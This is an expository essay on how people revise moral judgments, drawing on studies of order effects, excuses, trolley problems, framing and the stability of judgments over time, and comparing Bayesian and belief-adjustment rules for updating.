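New facts seem to influence judgments more than repeated arguments do. In one earlier study, after people reached a verdict, researchers gave them reasons against it, and few changed their minds. Most of the reasons appealed to moral rules and repeated parts of the story, so the people who kept their verdicts may have already considered those reasons and were not necessarily being stubborn.

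### The captain and the dolphins

Observers usually change their opinion of a person more when good behaviour turns bad than when bad behaviour turns good. Psychologists call this the *negativity bias*. Most of the evidence for it comes from reactions to a series of unrelated actions, but new information can also change how people interpret an earlier action. In one experiment, participants learned that a man had broken into his neighbours' houses and taken "precious things". They then learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children, and their automatic impressions of him turned from negative to positive. When participants learned instead that he had rescued a baby from train tracks on another occasion, their impressions improved but stayed negative.

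Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected “positivity bias”*, compared how people revise moral judgments for better and for worse, using 24 stories whose details could be reordered. In one, a fishing captain decides against buying expensive new nets that would kill fewer dolphins. In the "moral" opening, he would have to lay off many of his crew to pay for the nets. In the "immoral" opening, he sells dolphin fins on the black market. Each participant read one opening, rated the captain or his actions from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (completely moral), then learned the other motive and rated again. By the end, all participants had the same information.

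The first study had 122 participants, and its average ratings were as follows.

| | First rating | Final rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral opening, then the selfish motive | 4.01 | 3.34 | −0.67 |
| Immoral opening, then the excusing motive | 2.71 | 3.95 | +1.24 |

People revised their judgments more when the new motive excused the captain than when it incriminated him. This "positivity bias" is the opposite of what motivated blame predicts. A second study, with 549 participants, found the same pattern (judgments rose by 1.38 after favorable information and fell by 0.97 after unfavorable information), and so did a third, with 514 participants and eight of the stories (a rise of 1.09 and a fall of 0.79). When participants in the third study instead read two unrelated stories about the same person, unfavorable information changed their judgments slightly more than favorable information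 did, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

It is less clear that the asymmetry is a bias. Consider-free of order effects, a judge who cared only about the total information would give the complete story the same rating in either order. If that rating were 3.65, the judge would come down by 0.36 from a starting point of 4.01 and go up by 0.94 from 2.71. The rise would exceed the fall by 0.58, almost exactly the gap of 0.57 that Kim and colleagues found, even though the judge has no bias. The gap exists because a captain with both motives seems more like the captain with a hard choice than like the one with a black-market business. The "moral" openings were also fairly ambiguous, with an average rating at the midpoint of the scale, so the downward revisions did not start from high ratings.

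Kim and colleagues suggest instead that an excusing motive draws attention to the person's situation. Participants did say they learned more about the situation from the excusing motives, and those who said so raised their ratings more. But this accounted for only about 5% of the effect of direction in the second study, and judgments about whether the cause was external to the person accounted for about 9% in the third. Some of the improvement didn't require an excuse, since ratings in the first study still rose by 0.24 when the second part of an "immoral" story was supposed to be morally irrelevant. A few of these additions, such as a visit to one's parents, may have sounded mildly virtuous.

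The final ratings are more troubling than the changes, because people with the same information finished at 3.34 or 3.95 depending on which motive they learned last. Anchoring doesn't explain this path dependence. It would have kept people too close to their first judgments, so those who first learned that the captain was hard-pressed should have ended up thinking better of him than the others did, but they thought worse of him. People seem to have given the latest motive too much weight. Perhaps some of them took the order as information, since a black-market business that is revealed late looks like something the captain was hiding.

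People who give their first judgment too little weight can be as inconsistent as people who give it too much. A study that measures only how much people change their judgments may treat the whole change as evidence of open-mindedness, even when the new information warranted only part of it.

### Excuses that do not work

Experimenters have so far mostly chosen excuses that nearly everyone accepts. A refusal to revise is harder to interpret when the excuse itself is disputed, and the standard example is ignorance of a moral norm. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes factual from moral ignorance by contrasting a truck driver who doesn't know whether there are people in front of the truck with a diner who knows exactly how a steak was produced but doesn't know whether animals have a moral status that makes it wrong to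 eat them.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses people as factual ignorance does. Volitionists think it can, as long as the person took reasonable steps to find out what was right. On this view, a landlord who turned away tenants of another religion might be blameless if everyone around him had taught him that this was proper and he had honestly thought it over. Quality-of-will theorists, who base blame on a lack of proper concern for others, might excuse him only if he had no way to learn the truth or the moral question was very difficult.

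Theisen and Andow (2026), in *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance*, tested when not knowing that an act is wrong reduces blame. In two preregistered experiments, a total of 500 participants updated how much they blamed people for everyday wrongs and for not knowing that the acts were wrong. They blamed a person slightly less for both when the ignorance came from one-sided moral evidence. Whether the person had taken the proper steps to find out made no consistent difference. Participants also blamed people less when the moral question was difficult, whether or not ignorance served as an excuse.

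This seems to be a weak excuse compared with factual ignorance, which strongly affected blame in Cushman's stories. However, the studies' designs differ too much for an exact comparison.

Many participants did not believe the excuse, so the small effect is not clear evidence of motivated blame, in which people hear an excuse and refuse to accept it. Only a third passed both checks, which tested whether they accepted that the person had met their obligations and had seen only biased evidence. Among those who passed, ignorance reduced blame by a moderate to large amount. That analysis was exploratory, and people who accept such a premise may be more forgiving to begin with, but it still suggests that the main disagreement is about whether a conscientious person could fail to see that the act was wrong. Theisen and Andow conclude that people can in principle excuse moral ignorance but are often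 reluctant to believe that someone could not have known the moral truth. Two years earlier, Theisen had concluded that lay people do not see moral ignorance as an excuse.

An excuse can increase blame even when people believe it. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants, in which people who attributed a failure to forgetting usually received more blame than they would have otherwise. Participants tended to think that the person could and should have prevented the lapse. Listeners take "I forgot" as a sign that the speaker took too little care to remember, even though it sounds like a mitigating fact. An experimenter who had classified it as mitigating would have wrongly concluded that people resist excuses. The listeners were judging whether the lapse was preventable, as Monroe and Malle's participants did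 with accidents.

### Imagining an excuse

People can also soften a judgment without learning anything. Researchers in Ireland and Turkey asked participants to judge several acts. In one, an airline passenger doesn't want to sit next to a Muslim man and tells the stewardess to move him. Participants typically rated these acts at about 5 to 10 on a 0-to-100 scale of moral acceptability. They then completed the sentence "it would have been morally acceptable if…" and judged the act again. Many wrote that the Muslim man had been rude or threatening.

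The first of five experiments had 186 participants from the United States and Britain. One group had 20 seconds to read the instructions and the case and write down an excuse for the act. A second group had unlimited time, and a third gave the story a title instead. People who imagined an excuse raised their ratings a great deal, and by as much in 20 seconds as with no limit. Writing a title made no reliable difference. Across the experiments, ratings after 20 seconds rose to about 40 in the American and British samples and about 30 in the Turkish ones. Further reflection on the same excuse raised them again, but the immoral acts seldom got past the middle of the scale, which would have meant a reversed verdict.

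Most of these changes are not mistakes. The instructions told participants to judge the act "given the circumstances you have just written", so strictly speaking, nobody revised a judgment of the same act. For example, a passenger who objects to a rude neighbour has done something different from one who objects to a Muslim neighbour, and a person can excuse the first while condemning the second.

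The last experiment, with 120 students in Istanbul, addressed this problem by repeating the original description and asking for the judgment again. Ratings still rose, even though the students had no evidence that the man had been rude and had made it up themselves a minute earlier. The change is partly defensible, because the description never states why the passenger objected to his neighbour. A reader who assumed prejudice and then thought of another explanation has some reason to be less sure. How much less sure depends on how likely the other explanation is, and being able to think of it in 20 seconds doesn't make it likely.

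The experiments undermine one version of the motivated-blame account, in which condemning someone stops people from thinking of an excuse for them. Participants found excuses easily, but only because they were asked to. In real life an angry observer may never try, and the researchers note that they don't know how often people look for excuses unprompted.

### Blaming people one knows

Nearly all of these experiments used short descriptions of strangers, most of whom were invented. This especially complicates the socially regulated account, which holds that people follow the evidence because accusers face retaliation and demands for justification. If that is right, we might expect people to be careless about blaming a character in a survey, who can't retaliate, but Monroe and Malle's participants were careful. Perhaps they applied a habit they had learned in real life. Or perhaps people are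 fairly good at weighing simple facts when they have no stake in the answer, in which case the results are weaker evidence about social pressure than they seem.

Short stories also present the facts as settled. But when a friend misses your birthday and says her train was cancelled, you have to decide whether to believe her, and she has an interest in being believed. Kupfer and colleagues point out that real wrongdoing is often ambiguous and that evidence of someone's intentions may lie in their timing or expression. They expect people to rely on intentions even less outside the laboratory, because working them out takes more effort.

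A two-step experiment may also miss the point at which bias enters, because the experimenter decides what the participant learns and when. Outside the lab, someone who is furious with a colleague can avoid asking for an explanation, or ask only people who share the grievance. They might respond to every fact they hear in a graded and symmetric way and still judge the colleague unfairly, because they never heard the mitigating ones.

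The relationship itself also affects judgment. People go easier on relatives who do wrong and are harsher toward those who wrong a relative. The leniency might come from believing a brother's excuse more readily than a stranger's, or from believing both equally and forgiving the brother more. Kupfer and colleagues suspect that people interpret a relative's state of mind differently, but they found few studies that test this directly. If the driver's sister thinks the brakes are a better excuse because he is her brother, she has misjudged the evidence. If she agrees with everyone else about the brakes and still blames him less, she disagrees with them about what she owes him.

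## How judgments change when nothing relevant has changed

People's moral judgments change depending on which story they read beforehand, or whether a survey asks for a number or a yes or no. The driver's sister can at least defend going easier on him, but hardly anyone would defend calling an act wrong for either of these reasons. Some philosophers conclude from such effects that we shouldn't trust moral intuitions without further support.

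### Philosophers and the trolley

In the story of the captain and the dolphins, the order of the facts affected the final rating. Most research on order effects instead changes the order of whole cases, usually Switch and Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such pairs to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The percentages below show what share of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating.

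| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialise or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch as about equally bad. Those who read Switch first often approved of it but still condemned Push. Philosophers, including the 91 with a PhD and a background in ethics, were as susceptible to this order effect as everyone else. Order also affected judgments about moral luck, as in Cushman's story of the two drunk drivers, and about the difference between harming someone and failing to help.

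At the end, participants said whether they accepted the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is a standard justification for treating Push as worse than Switch. Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The gap was wider when the order of the moral luck cases encouraged the same pattern of judgment: 70% endorsed the doctrine when both orders encouraged treating paired cases differently, compared with 28% when both encouraged treating them alike. Some philosophers seem to have let the order of the cases influence their verdicts and then chosen a principle that fit those verdicts.

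Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. This fairly large effect, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, moved the average from mildly good to mildly bad. Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

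The researchers also asked half of the participants to reflect. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and the researchers encouraged them to think of arguments on both sides and of other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case instead of 49. They were less likely to rate the two cases the same, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. A philosopher might spend months on a problem, so the experiment shows only that a minute or two of reflection doesn't reduce the effect of order.

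The effect on principles did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading the other case first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the surrounding questions were different and only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with the earlier research were in the conditions closest to the original. But philosophers' views of another principle, about harming people face to face, did depend on whether they had read Push or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trap door. So the cases people have just read may well influence which principles they accept, but the evidence that order alone has this effect is mixed.

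### Why Push affects Switch more than Switch affects Push

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that in earlier studies the order of two cases affected judgments of one but had little effect on judgments of the other. In one study, 94% of participants accepted turning the trolley when that case came first, but only 78% did after reading about pushing someone off a footbridge. Slightly under half accepted pushing in either order. If people simply wanted to be consistent, we might expect their first judgment to influence their second whichever case came first.

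The researchers suspected that a negative verdict on one case carries over to another that people would otherwise judge more favourably, and that it carries over more easily when the cases are similar. To test this, they put three intermediate cases between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only slightly from the next. Fifty participants read the five cases in order from one end or the other and rated from 1 to 6 whether the person in the story should act. In every case, acting would kill one person and save three.

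| | Rated alone | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

The ratings in the first column came from separate groups of 20 people, each of which saw only one case. The order of the cases reversed the majority verdict on Switch. About 70% of participants thought the person should turn the train when they judged Switch first, but about 70% thought he should not when they judged it last. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 later rejected Switch too. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved by the time they reached Push.

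The study had only 25 people in each order and didn't compare the gradual sequence with an abrupt one, so it is weak evidence that the small steps made the effect larger. The larger 2015 study also found that judgments of Push change a little after people judge Switch, so the influence runs in both directions, though unequally.

A firm no affects later answers more than a firm yes does, so the effect can't just be that a strong first answer makes later answers strong too. Wiegmann and colleagues consider two better explanations. One is that people may feel more need to justify forbidding something than permitting it. Someone who rejects Push might think "you must not kill an innocent person" and then notice that turning the train also kills an innocent person, whereas someone who permits Switch may never formulate a rule to apply to Push. The other explanation is emotional. Pushing a man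 to his death is upsetting, and the feeling might linger and affect the next judgment, while the calmer reasoning behind Switch is too weak to overcome the reaction to Push.

The two explanations make different predictions. If people carry over a rule, writing down why turning the trolley is permissible should give them one to apply to Push and make Push seem more acceptable. If they carry over a feeling, an unrelated gruesome story should make Switch seem worse. The experiment included neither test, but the trap-door case gives some indication of which is right. Participants in 2015 rated dropping the victim less bad than pushing him (4.5 against 5.3). Yet reading about the drop first raised the share who rated it the same as Switch by 24 percentage points, slightly more than the 21 points for Push. That fits a rule better than a feeling, since the milder case had at least as large an effect.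 The effect could also be that large because pulling a lever to drop someone resembles pulling a switch.

### Asking the same question in a different way

People can also give conflicting verdicts because of how a researcher asks for them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with a total of 719 participants to look for failures of *procedure invariance*, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking a question should produce the same ranking of the options. Consumers often violate it, for instance by choosing one product but naming a higher price for another.

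The studies compared two kinds of killing. In one, someone kills a person directly and violently to save many others. In the other, someone kills a person indirectly, through some mechanism, to save a few. When participants rated these acts separately, they judged the direct killing worse. When they saw both acts together, they judged the indirect killing worse.

An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives average ratings for one such comparison, in which the direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect one saved 5. Higher ratings mean participants judged the act more right.

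| | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated separately | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Rated together | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The last two numbers are nearly equal, so the comparison did more to remove the preference for indirect killing than to create the opposite one. This is probably because "saves 100 people" is hard to evaluate in isolation, whereas the violence is vivid with or without a comparison. The number is easier to appreciate next to a case in which only five people survive.

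Another reversal came from *matching*, in which participants filled in a missing number of lives to make two acts equally right, instead of choosing between them. Suppose Maya says that killing one person directly to save 40 would be as right as killing one indirectly to save 5. Her answer implies that direct killing to save 100 is better than indirect killing to save 5, because 100 is more than 40. But if we ask her which act is better, she may choose the indirect killing. On average, matching answers favoured direct killing in 92% of pairs, while people who chose between the acts favoured it in 60%. When 134 students did both tasks about two weeks apart, the figures were 86% for matching and 53% for choosing or rating.

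Matching requires people to give a number, which probably makes them think mainly about numbers. An absolutist who thinks that no number of lives could justify the violence has no sensible answer to give. If she writes down a figure to get through the task, it may count as a willingness to trade. Some of the gap may therefore come from forcing people to express a view they do not hold.

The poster's results also matter for philosophers who want to use common sense to find the threshold at which killing becomes permissible. Participants asked whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50 said yes in an average of 4.0 out of 6 cases. Those asked for the smallest number of lives that would make it right gave a number no higher than 50 in about 5.6 of the 6. Philosophers would therefore get a lower threshold by asking how many lives are enough than by asking whether 50 are enough.

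These effects also occur outside trolley problems. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people across three studies to compare a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. Participants prioritized effectiveness more when they matched the treatments than when they chose between them or rated them, and more when they saw the treatments together than one after the other.

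Seeing two cases together gives people more to go on, but it doesn't lead them all to the same view. Barak Corren (2016) found that people who considered the two trolley problems together tended to stop caring whether the death was intended. Some then favoured acting in both cases, and others favoured acting in neither. Comparison made each person's judgments more uniform across the cases, but it may have increased disagreement between people.

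Moral judgments can change when only the wording of a problem changes. In a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave their participants this problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were described by how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

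One defence is that participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200, and "600 people will die" as at least 600, which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. But then the wording should have mattered as much in the second problem they read as in the first. Instead, their answers to the second problem were closer to those people usually give under the opposite wording, as if the first problem had influenced them.

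### Asking again a week later

The researchers in all these studies changed something, even if it was irrelevant, but people's answers also vary when the question stays the same. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) describes a study, conducted with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which people judged the same six dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death to prevent five. For example, a surgeon could cut a patient's artery to obtain organs for five others, or a man on a pier could make a noise that would draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward one. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names each time so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories and repeat their earlier answers.

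Among the 288 participants in the analysis of the first two rounds, the average correlation between a person's two ratings of the same dilemma was 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings kept the same relative positions, and 0 would mean that the first gave no indication of the second. About 49% of ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict. Of the participants, 46% reversed none of their six verdicts and most of the others reversed only a few, so the instability didn't come mainly from a handful of careless people.

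Rehren found that judgments about the dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two widely used questionnaires about moral values, even though the dilemmas were designed to be hard.

The results suggest that participants did not have good reasons for most of the changes they made during the week. We would expect most judgments revised for good reasons to last, but people who had changed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again in the third. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to change. Participants could still have had good reasons in particular cases, since people often don't know why they changed their minds.

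One of those causes may be measurement error. A person whose view lies somewhere between 4 and 5 has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. Others may misread a story or click the wrong number. If each rating consists of a fixed opinion plus random error, a correlation of 0.66 means that about a third of the variation in ratings is error. The correlation could therefore be this low even if nobody's opinion changed.

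Rounding is unlikely to explain the reversals, which averaged more than three and a half points on a scale that spans only six. But a few people may have misread the scale, on which a *low* number meant that the person should act. An inattentive participant who took 7 to mean strong approval would seem to have changed their mind dramatically. Asking people to explain their answers, or to confirm them in words, would catch such mistakes.

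Whatever the cause, some verdicts change when people simply answer the same question again. The share that change is the *noise floor* for any test of a new fact or argument. If 20% of people reverse a verdict a week after reading an argument, and 14% would have done so anyway, the argument raised the reversal rate by only 6 percentage points. The noise floor probably depends on the delay between answers, so researchers should measure it over the same interval they use to test the argument.

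The opposite mistake is to infer from a small difference between groups that few people are affected. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act described one way, and 50% of another group approve of it described a second way. The wording might change the verdicts of only 10% of people. But it could also move 50% from approval to disapproval and 40% from disapproval to approval, so that it affects 90% of people and most of the changes cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for this sort of reason that researchers must also give both versions to the same people. They did so for four types of framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. In such studies, however, people who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer to look consistent.

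### The argument that moral intuitions are unreliable

Philosophers often test a moral theory against intuitions about cases, as Thomson did when she used Switch against Foot's principle. Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that order and framing effects make these intuitions a poor foundation. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral intuition is a verdict that someone accepts without inferring it from anything else. We are justified in trusting it without further support only if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually gives correct verdicts.
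2. People's intuitions about the same act vary with order, wording and the way a researcher asks the question.
3. These things have no bearing on whether the act is right, so when they lead to conflicting verdicts, at least one verdict is mistaken.
4. This happens often enough to make the process unreliable, at least for many cases.
5. So we aren't justified in trusting those intuitions without further support.

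The conclusion doesn't imply that any particular intuition is false, or that nobody knows right from wrong. Someone could still be justified in believing that pushing the man is wrong if they had a good argument for it.

An intuitionist, who thinks that some moral beliefs need no argument, could deny that intuitions depend on a reliable process. Perhaps anyone who properly understands what torture and amusement are can see that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But as McDonald (2021) explains, a common defence of intuitionism is that intuitions can be justified because the process behind them is reliable, even if the person has no reason to think it is reliable. Evidence about how the process performs therefore bears on that defence. However, this evidence comes mostly from difficult cases, and it doesn't justify concluding that people's opposition to torture for fun also depends on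 what they read a minute earlier.

### How much error the effects imply

The weakest point in the argument is whether the effects are large enough to support it, since many are small. If 14% of verdicts reverse within a week, at least one verdict in each reversed pair is wrong, so the guaranteed error rate across both occasions is only 7%. The true rate could be much higher, because people can be wrong without changing their minds, but the instability doesn't show that they are. The guaranteed rate is about half in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, because the verdicts on Switch split about evenly when both orders are combined. Part of that error comes from ordinary disagreement, though, since about 30% of the participants in each order dissented from the majority.

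Wiegmann and colleagues think a change in an intuition's strength isn't enough to show that the intuition is flawed. If everyone strongly approves of an act under one description and mildly approves of it under another, they still agree about what to do. That seems right for permissibility but less convincing for blame, because how much we blame someone can determine how severely we treat them.

Small errors can also add up. If a theory depends on five independent intuitions, each with a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is only 59%. And someone who resists the influence of order may still be swayed by other irrelevant factors, such as wording or who else is in the room.

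Order can also affect judgments about what people see and hear, yet we still trust our senses. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have used this comparison to argue that the existence of order effects alone proves little. But we can measure a line that looks longer than it is, and we have no similar way to check whether pushing the man is wrong. We therefore have to rely more on whether moral intuitions stay the same under different conditions. By that standard, the verdict on Push does well and the verdict on Switch does badly. Even so, a stable verdict could be wrong, particularly if it is stable because of a strong emotional reaction.

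### Whether experts do better

The *expertise defence* holds that philosophers' trained intuitions may be reliable even if other people's are not. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, explains that this objection was reasonable when experimenters had tested almost only lay people. It doesn't seem fair to judge philosophers by undergraduates' answers, just as it wouldn't be fair to judge radiologists by how well passers-by read an X-ray.

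The defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's, not just different. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's summary, changing who did the act affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction.

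Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own results are the most direct evidence against the defence. The order of the cases affected philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem, or already had a stable opinion about it, at least as much as it affected other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That difference is bigger than the one among the remaining philosophers (42% and 52%), though this may be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 specialists.

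The philosopher Regina Rini finds these results puzzling because someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember what they think about it, and the order of the questions can't change that memory. She suggests that the philosophers who were affected may never have settled on a view, or may know that their reactions vary. They don't threaten the method unless they also build theories on those reactions. Asking philosophers whether they have a "stable opinion" is a poor way to learn whether they have settled on a view, because few professionals will want to call their own opinions unstable.

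Rini proposes testing philosophers who use a given intuition in their work and believe it is reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman concede that they wouldn't expect the order of the cases to sway someone like Thomson. But this exception covers very few philosophers, and even their intuitions may be unreliable. A philosopher who has defended a verdict in print for thirty years will probably repeat it whatever order the cases come in, but she might have reached a different verdict if she had first met them in the opposite order.

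### Learning from the earlier case

The most promising reply is that order is sometimes relevant. A person who reads Push may realise that saving more lives doesn't justify everything, which gives them a reason to look more critically at Switch, just as a good argument would. Horne and Livengood therefore distinguish changes that occur as people work through the cases from differences that remain after everyone has seen all of them. Only the differences that remain are clearly worrying order effects.

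Most experiments can't show whether people learned from earlier cases or were just swayed by the order, because participants rate each case before seeing the next. In Wiegmann and colleagues' study, the computer prevented people from changing earlier answers, so someone who approved of turning the train and regretted that answer after reading Push couldn't revise it. If participants could rate all five cases again at the end, those who had learned something should agree with each other more, whichever order they had followed.

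The question about double effect came closer to such a test, since the philosophers answered it after reading both cases. The gap between 62% and 46% in 2012 was therefore hard to explain as learning. But that finding did not reappear in 2015, which makes the reply stronger than it was.

Learning still isn't a very plausible explanation for the change in philosophers' judgments. More than three-quarters of those in the 2015 study already knew about trolley problems and double effect, so a short paragraph probably didn't teach them anything new about Push. Learning also can't explain why people choose differently when the same outcome is described in terms of deaths instead of survivors, or why they reverse their verdict on the same story a week later.

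If people do learn from comparing cases, giving them another chance to judge should make them more consistent. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested this by asking people to judge pairs of morally equivalent cases again, either separately or side by side, and in some cases after a prompt to check their own consistency. It reports that repeated evaluation reduces inconsistency. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct unstable intuitions by reflecting on them, but a person can remove an inconsistency by giving up either verdict. Someone who approves of Switch and condemns an equivalent case might end up approving of both or condemning both, and consistency alone is no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

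## Rules of updating that do and do not depend on order

Anyone who calls an order effect a mistake assumes that a good way of combining information would give the same result in either order. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed rules for changing one's mind as information comes in, and only some of these rules give the same result regardless of order.

### Multiplying the odds

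Suppose Tom has knocked a colleague's laptop off a desk, and Ana wonders whether he meant to. At first she thinks intent and accident are equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then learns that Tom had threatened to break the laptop. She thinks such a threat is four times as likely if he meant to do it as if he didn't, so its *likelihood ratio* is 4. She also learns that the floor by the desk was wet, which she thinks is a third as likely if he meant to do it as if he didn't, so its ratio is 1/3.

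*Bayesian conditioning*, the standard rule in probability theory, tells Ana to multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio of each new fact.

| | Start | After the first fact | After both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, then wet floor | 1 (50%) | 4 (80%) | 4/3 (57%) |
| Wet floor, then threat | 1 (50%) | 1/3 (25%) | 4/3 (57%) |

Which fact came first strongly affects Ana's confidence halfway through but not her final confidence, because multiplying numbers in any order gives the same product. This property is called *commutativity*. Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?* gives the example of a detective who finds the murder weapon in the maid's room and also hears testimony about her alibi. The detective should end up with the same guarded suspicion whichever comes first.

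The result holds only if Ana ends up with the same facts in either order, is certain of them, and uses a ratio for the second fact that takes the first into account. Suppose she thinks that a man who makes threats might wait for a wet floor so that he can claim he slipped. Once she knows about the threat, the wet floor is weaker evidence of an accident, with a ratio of perhaps 1/2, and she finishes at odds of 2. If she learns about the floor first, its ratio is still 1/3, so the threat's ratio must be 6 instead of 4 to give the same odds. Someone who notices the connection in one order but misses it in the other will show an order effect because they have misapplied the rule.

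The result of Bayesian conditioning still depends on the starting point. Ben, who already distrusts Tom and starts at odds of 3, will finish at odds of 4, or 80%, after learning the same two facts. These numbers don't measure blame, so Ana still has to decide how much to blame Tom when she thinks there is a 57% chance he did it on purpose.

The rule is much harder to apply when Ana is unsure about a moral principle, such as the principle that it is always wrong to kill one person as a means of saving others. She can estimate how often people who mean harm make threats, but it is less clear what she should expect to observe if the principle is true that she wouldn't observe if it were false. Her horror at the thought of pushing the man off the footbridge might count as evidence, but its likelihood ratio depends on how reliable her intuitions are, which is in dispute. Many philosophers also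 think that basic moral principles are either necessarily true or necessarily false. If so, one of the two likelihoods she needs is the probability of her reaction given something impossible.

New arguments don't fit conditioning well either. An ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, so she could learn nothing from Thomson's use of Switch against Foot's principle. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) note in *Jeffrey Pooling* that conditioning can be difficult more generally, because people may never have considered how much a given piece of evidence should count, and even those who have may find the calculation too demanding.

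### Moving part of the way

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a *belief-adjustment model* of how people revise their opinions in practice. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that, in this model, a person who gives an estimate after each piece of information anchors on their current opinion and adjusts it.

In a simple version, each fact points to some level of blame, and the person moves a fraction *w* of the way toward it:

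new blame = old blame + *w* × (level the fact points to − old blame)

Suppose Ana's blame for Tom starts at 50 out of 100. One fact points to 90 and the other to 10.

| | Start | After the first fact | After both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 then 10, moving 1/2 each time | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| 10 then 90, moving 1/2 each time | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90 then 10, moving 1/2 and then 1/3 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 then 90, moving 1/2 and then 1/3 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

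When Ana moves halfway each time, the last fact makes up half of her final opinion, while the first fact and her starting opinion make up a quarter each. When she moves halfway and then a third of the way, all three count equally, and she ends up at the average of 50, 90 and 10. To keep the weights equal, she would move a quarter of the way for the next fact and a fifth for the one after that. She therefore has to remember how many facts she has heard, which may be why people don't update this way reliably.

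Hogarth and Einhorn's model also includes a *contrast effect*. According to *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), the more strongly people believe something, the more a negative fact lowers their belief and the less a positive fact raises it. The model therefore predicts that people will give the latest information too much weight when the evidence is mixed, but that order won't matter when all the evidence points the same way.

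Suppose, for example, that an incriminating fact moves blame half of the remaining distance to 100, and an excuse moves it half of the remaining distance to 0. Starting from 50, blame goes to 75 and then 37.5 if the incriminating fact comes first, but to 25 and then 62.5 if the excuse comes first. If the excuse is replaced by a second incriminating fact that moves blame a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, blame ends at 80 in either order, after passing through 75 or 60.

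*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. With inconsistent evidence, the latest item had too much influence, and this effect was larger when the items were further apart. The simple rule also implies a larger effect in that case, since the final results from the two orders differ by *w*² times the distance between the facts (here, a quarter of 80, or 20). The effect persisted even when participants had training to help them understand the task.

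People who rated the fishing captain also gave too much weight to the latest motive. The two groups' ratings were 1.30 points apart after one motive and 0.61 points apart in the opposite direction after both. If people always move the same fraction of the way, the second gap should be *w* times the first, so *w* would be about 0.47. That is close to the one half in the example, but it doesn't confirm the model, because some value of *w* would fit any second gap that was smaller than the first and in the opposite direction.

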